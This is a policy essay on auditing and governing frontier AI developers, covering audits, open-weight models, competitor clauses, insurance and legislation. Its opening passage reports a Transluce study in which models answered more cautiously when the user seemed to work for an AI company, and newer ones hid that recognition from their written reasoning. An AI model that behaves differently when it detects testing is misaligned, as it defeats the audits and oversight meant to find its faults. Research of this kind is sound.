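Even someone with full access might miss a problem, because a model may behave differently during a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit research group. Its researchers gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously. The average effect was small, but the behaviour has become harder to spot because newer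 models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did.

An AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and the other industries have no close equivalent. A factory's owner might reduce emissions for an inspection, but the chimney can't do so by itself. An AI auditor may therefore need tests that neither the company nor the model can anticipate.

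### Who chooses the auditor?

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as merchants do under the card networks' rules and as Gujarat's plants did before the trial there. The published commitments don't set a fee, require anyone to recheck a sample of the results, or stop a company from replacing an auditor it finds too strict. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from formal requirements for auditors.

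Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are stricter than that. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic staff. The organisation's success also shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

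The main limitation is that the policy rarely requires a full review. It requires one only when the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader can't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether the public version leaves out that much. The trust can ask for a review at other times, and Anthropic can choose to have one.

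Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators. METR has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that undermined Gujarat's audits, but it still needs the companies' permission for access.

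That kind of access could create a different conflict. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to talk to staff more than they need a million documents. But an auditor who has a desk at the company and joins staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also worry about Anthropic's right to remove sensitive material from the published findings, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

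The nuclear institute partly avoided this problem by sending teams to visit a plant and then leave. Visits may not be enough for AI, because a company can train and start using a new model between them. Some closeness is probably worth accepting in order to see what happens inside a company, provided that somebody less close can check the results.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government license private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from some lawsuits over what their users do. The government could remove a careless certifier, which nobody can do under the accord. Developers might still look for the most lenient certifier, and Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom.

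Without something like that, a lot depends on each company's willingness to act on bad news. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide by itself when to resume.

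There may also be too few qualified auditors, since six of the richest companies in the world are now supposed to hire them by the same date. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the team that built the model, and Krywko reports that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

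## What can be done about AI developers outside the commitments?

An auditor can examine only developers that agree to be audited, and some developers of very capable models have agreed to little or nothing. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including four that joined later, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists only 12 companies with a published framework. At least eight signatories had therefore not kept their main promise, and other developers never signed.

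### Who is outside?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compares nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded them using evidence up to 3 June.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Published a framework? | EU code of practice | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
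| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Signed | C |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | Declined | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | Signed | No | No public position | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Not signed | No | No public position | D- |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not signed | No | No public position | F |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | No | Signed | F |

Whether a company signed the commitments is a poor guide to its grade. Mistral signed both documents and came last, while xAI, which has a framework, scored below two Chinese developers without one. The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses, and one of the 37 indicators is support for a statement that the institute organised, so small differences in grade mean little. But all four developers without a framework got an F for assessing their models' risks, so they have given outsiders very little evidence about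 what those models can do.

Chinese developers have made some promises at home. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a national industry alliance's commitments, which covered safety teams and red-team tests but set no danger thresholds. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has published a safety framework. Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies to assess and register many of the chatbots they offer to the public, but these rules mostly concern the content chatbots produce and don't cover purely internal research.

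The index's reviewers criticized these companies for "complete passivity" in leaving catastrophic risks to the government. That is a little harsh, since a company can abandon a voluntary framework more easily than it can ignore a law. But a rule about political content doesn't stop someone from misusing a model's knowledge of viruses.

### Models that anyone can download

Several of these developers release open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't see how people use it, close an account or recall a copy. Ball notes that users can also remove the model's safeguards, often with little computing power. But open weights help scientists and smaller companies, and Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the added risk.

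The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed models on sale. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the most capable models than this estimate suggests.

Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to help people make a known biological weapon, and its developer blocks dangerous requests. If open-weight models are six months behind, anyone could download a similarly capable model in July. The safeguards would have given governments six months to prepare, which is valuable but temporary. If the lag were two weeks, the safeguards would achieve very little against anyone willing to wait.

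The lag in dangerous abilities may differ from the lag on general benchmarks, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models trained without such material were much harder to retrain for harmful biology. Their models were small, and a model trained this way can still use dangerous information that a user supplies.

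### When a competitor drops its safeguards

A company outside the commitments can also affect what careful developers do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 organisations with frameworks judged the risk of their models partly by comparison with models already available elsewhere. Some frameworks therefore let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them.

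These clauses are fairly new. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none. Anthropic's 2023 policy had one only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic promised to consult governments first. A year later, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk.

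OpenAI's current clause requires a public announcement, safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and two further checks. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the situation had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

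Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows weaker protection against theft if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. It describes its security recommendations as useful only "if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its clause with promises that depend on competitors in a different way. It promises to delay if it is clearly ahead. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards, and to delay until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

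The word "all" gives a single outsider a lot of influence. If five competitors make a convincing case and a sixth does not, Anthropic's promise to match the five no longer applies. Anthropic could still pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

The person who led the policy's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had always included a warning that key promises might change if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter replied that if a promise depended on what competitors did, its wording should have made that explicit.

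### Does one company's restraint protect anyone?

The argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally capable model has none. Someone the careful company refuses can use the other model. The careful company also bears extra costs and may fall behind, losing its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rules.

For deliberate misuse, this argument depends on whether people know about the unprotected model and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues doubt that this is always true. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Thirty know of a model without safeguards, and the other 70 try a popular model that refuses 90% of them. If the people it refuses give up, the popular model's safeguards stop 63 people. If its developer relaxed those safeguards to match the unprotected model, they would stop nobody.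 The argument would be right if all 100 knew they could use the unprotected model instead, because the popular model's safeguards would then stop nobody anyway.

The argument is weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does more harm as more people use it, whatever other chatbots do. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about losing control of a model. If each of six models independently has a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 5.9%. If one company removes the risk from its own model, the total falls to 4.9%, about a sixth lower, even if no other company does the same.

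Critics worry that each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the next one an excuse to do the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor limits this, because a series of such decisions would end slightly above the level of the first company to drop its safeguards. Google DeepMind's clause sets no such floor. Even with a floor, the least careful developer of a comparable model would largely determine how careful the others had to be. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

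A company that wanted to use its clause would also have to know what its competitor's model can do and how good that model's safeguards are. Developers struggle to assess these things for their own models, and a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to underrate its competitor's precautions.

Events in autumn 2026 suggest that a leading developer can hold back for a while without waiting for others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic revealed a delay in training its models. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (凤凰网, 2026), puts the delay at six weeks. It adds that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after a series of security incidents, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

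Both companies still sell some of the strongest models available. But six weeks is less than half of a three-month lead over open-weight models, so this is weak evidence that either company would accept a year's delay. The Future of Life Institute had reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

The clauses therefore make most sense for misuse that a freely available model already makes easy, and very little sense for accidents or loss of control, where every careless developer adds to the danger.

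### What could reach an outsider?

Other industries have put pressure on companies that never joined a scheme, and most of their methods have an equivalent in AI. The table shows how far each method could reach.

| Method | American company selling access to a model | Foreign company doing the same | Copies of weights already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and app-store contracts | Yes | Yes, if it uses those services | Only copies running on those services |
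| Lawsuits and compulsory insurance | Yes | Only if it has assets or sales within reach | Perhaps the developer, but rarely the users |
| Government purchasing | If it wants government customers | Rarely | No |
| Published comparisons | If customers care | If customers care | No |
| Free tools and advice | Yes | Yes | Mostly future versions |
| A law for every developer | Yes | Where it does business | Can forbid use but can't recall copies |

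**Contracts.** Card networks impose security rules on shops through the banks that the shops depend on. Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run many large models, could impose rules on AI developers in a similar way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for the US government to make cloud companies identify customers who develop advanced AI, and for these companies to keep records and help enforce the rules.

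Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling models while people use them, and found that 15 rely on technology that big providers already use commercially. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not especially skilled, and none is adequate against a capable state. They are also much less effective when people run models on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests intrudes more on privacy than monitoring a few long training runs.

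The biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. If they agreed to refuse to serve developers without a safety framework, it would look a lot like an attempt to shut out competitors. A legal requirement would avoid some of that suspicion.

App stores have a similar power over chatbots. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy in January 2025, after the country's privacy regulator began questioning the company, but anyone could still download its model weights.

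**Liability.** The chip-card rule made shops with old terminals pay for counterfeit fraud. Ball's plan for certifying AI developers would put similar pressure on developers that chose not to be certified, because they would get no protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers. That pressure works only if a developer expects victims to sue and win. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, whereas a bank can trace a counterfeit payment to one shop. A foreign developer without American assets could ignore the court's ruling, and an open-weight developer could blame whoever removed the safeguards.

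Liability could also weaken the case for competitor clauses. Williams and colleagues compare AI developers to mines that each exposed the same worker to asbestos. In some countries a court can hold every mine responsible, even though better protection at any one of them would not have prevented the illness.

**Compulsory insurance.** A company can't pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion caused $100 billion of damage, its owners would lose at most $10 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent the rest. Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, but not for routine harms, from one specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the main developers. The insurer could refuse to cover a careless developer, and each developer would have a reason to support strict inspections because it would help to pay for the others' accidents. Trout would not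 let a developer meet the requirement by owning an insurer that covers only that developer.

Premiums for compulsory insurance would be partly guesswork because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on, although insurers have had to price nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurers also couldn't inspect thousands of people running their own modified copies of a model. Compulsory insurance therefore looks promising for a few large companies that one country can regulate, but much less promising for anyone else.

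**Purchasing.** OpenAI has proposed a federal framework whose "procurement gate" would make safety requirements a condition of selling to the government, much as the US now restricts where federally funded scientists buy DNA. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that this gate, like the audits in the plan, relies on test methods that do not yet exist. A developer that could not expect to sell to the US government would also lose nothing by ignoring the requirements.

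Government buyers don't always want more safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then lost a Pentagon contract.

Britain's payments regulator could make banks supply the figures it published, but the Future of Life Institute has to compare AI developers using public documents and a voluntary survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's ranking after publishing a fuller framework. However, the institute points out that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and these probably explain Meta's decision to publish better than the ranking does.

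Free software helps small DNA suppliers afford screening. Among AI developers, help would be more useful to small firms that adapt other companies' models than to Alibaba, which can already pay for safety staff. Ansari cites researchers who think such small firms should get voluntary guidance before governments regulate them directly. Open-weight developers could also benefit from advice on what to leave out of their training data, at least for models they have not yet released.

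### One law for every developer

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay that proposed five principles for AI legislation and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Congress has passed little AI legislation so far. Stanton reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House might resist.

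Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards. It proposed limits, which could change over time, on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards each time models cross a new threshold. 凤凰网 notes that the proposal had less detail than Anthropic's and did not mention government. Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, but without enforcement, the limits won't restrain a company that never agreed to them.

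A shared limit also needs a shared measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better, and Pachocki expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. However, companies split text into these pieces, called tokens, in different ways. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token.

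Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, with a total error of 91 on this scale. The one that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into 160 scores 0.57 and appears to have gone well past the limit. Both score 0.91 per word, so measuring by the word would solve this particular problem. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't fully capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's own figures, because they come from its internal code.

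Governments can already act quickly against a closed model. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model that way. A law could stop the next release or forbid companies from hosting a dangerous model, but copies would remain on private computers around the world.

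National laws also do not cover developers abroad. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify.

### Warning one another about misuse

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's trade body, can already exchange some warnings without a new law. Under an agreement announced in 2025, they share information about weaknesses in their safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and newly discovered abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum said in February 2026 that members had successfully shared such information. It did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they reported, so outsiders can't tell whether the system catches many repeat offenders.

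Non-members can't count on receiving these private warnings, but they can read what the companies publish. Since early 2024, OpenAI has regularly described misuse it has stopped, and in November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which attackers had used its AI. Any developer can learn from these reports what to look for. The reports are less useful for stopping a particular attacker, who may have changed accounts by the time a report appears, or may be running an open-weight model at home, which doesn't require an account.

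Ball warns that developers who exchange safety information directly could break antitrust rules, and suggests that a government or private body pass it on instead. The legal risk depends on what they share. A hacker's email address reveals little about a company's plans, but details of an unreleased model could help competitors coordinate their launches. Agreeing to delay new models would probably be even riskier unless a law allowed it. An intermediary could also warn non-members without revealing which company had found the problem, although some weaknesses would be too sensitive to share with a developer with poor security.

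### How AI differs from the other industries

Because AI developers have no agreed list of forbidden items, a cloud company or insurer that wanted to reject unsafe models would first have to decide what unsafe means.

Because there are few leading AI developers, a regulator could inspect all of them, which would be much harder with 200 DNA suppliers. But with so few, one company's refusal can also change what the others are willing to promise, as Anthropic's conditions show.

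The rules also have to change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and a law that fixed the technical details could be out of date before it took effect. A government can stop a DNA supplier that doesn't screen by closing the business, because the supplier has to make and ship every order. But closing an open-weight developer after it has released a model wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

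### Would the rules just keep competitors out?

The companies asking for rules are also among those that can best afford to comply with them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes Amodei as again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier developer, and reports little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

Even a rule that looks neutral could favour the companies that wrote it. Suppose a law required every developer to monitor how people use its models. Closed developers could comply fairly easily, but open-weight developers usually couldn't, so the companies that sell access to closed models would lose some of their cheapest competition.

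Supporters of regulation can reply that the rules need not apply to small firms. California's requirement to publish a framework already covers only large developers, and Anthropic recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Exempting small firms answers most of the objection for start-ups, but it doesn't help a large open-weight developer, whose difficulty with a monitoring rule isn't the cost.

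A rule that specified a result would be fairer. It could require that a model give no significant help with known biological weapons, even after a tester has tried to retrain it. A closed developer might pass by controlling access and protecting its weights from theft, and an open-weight developer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Someone other than the developers would have to write the test, because developers could choose a test that suited their own products.

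Companies that write their own rules can also make them too weak. The White House accord leaves so much to each company that it would hardly keep anyone out of the market.
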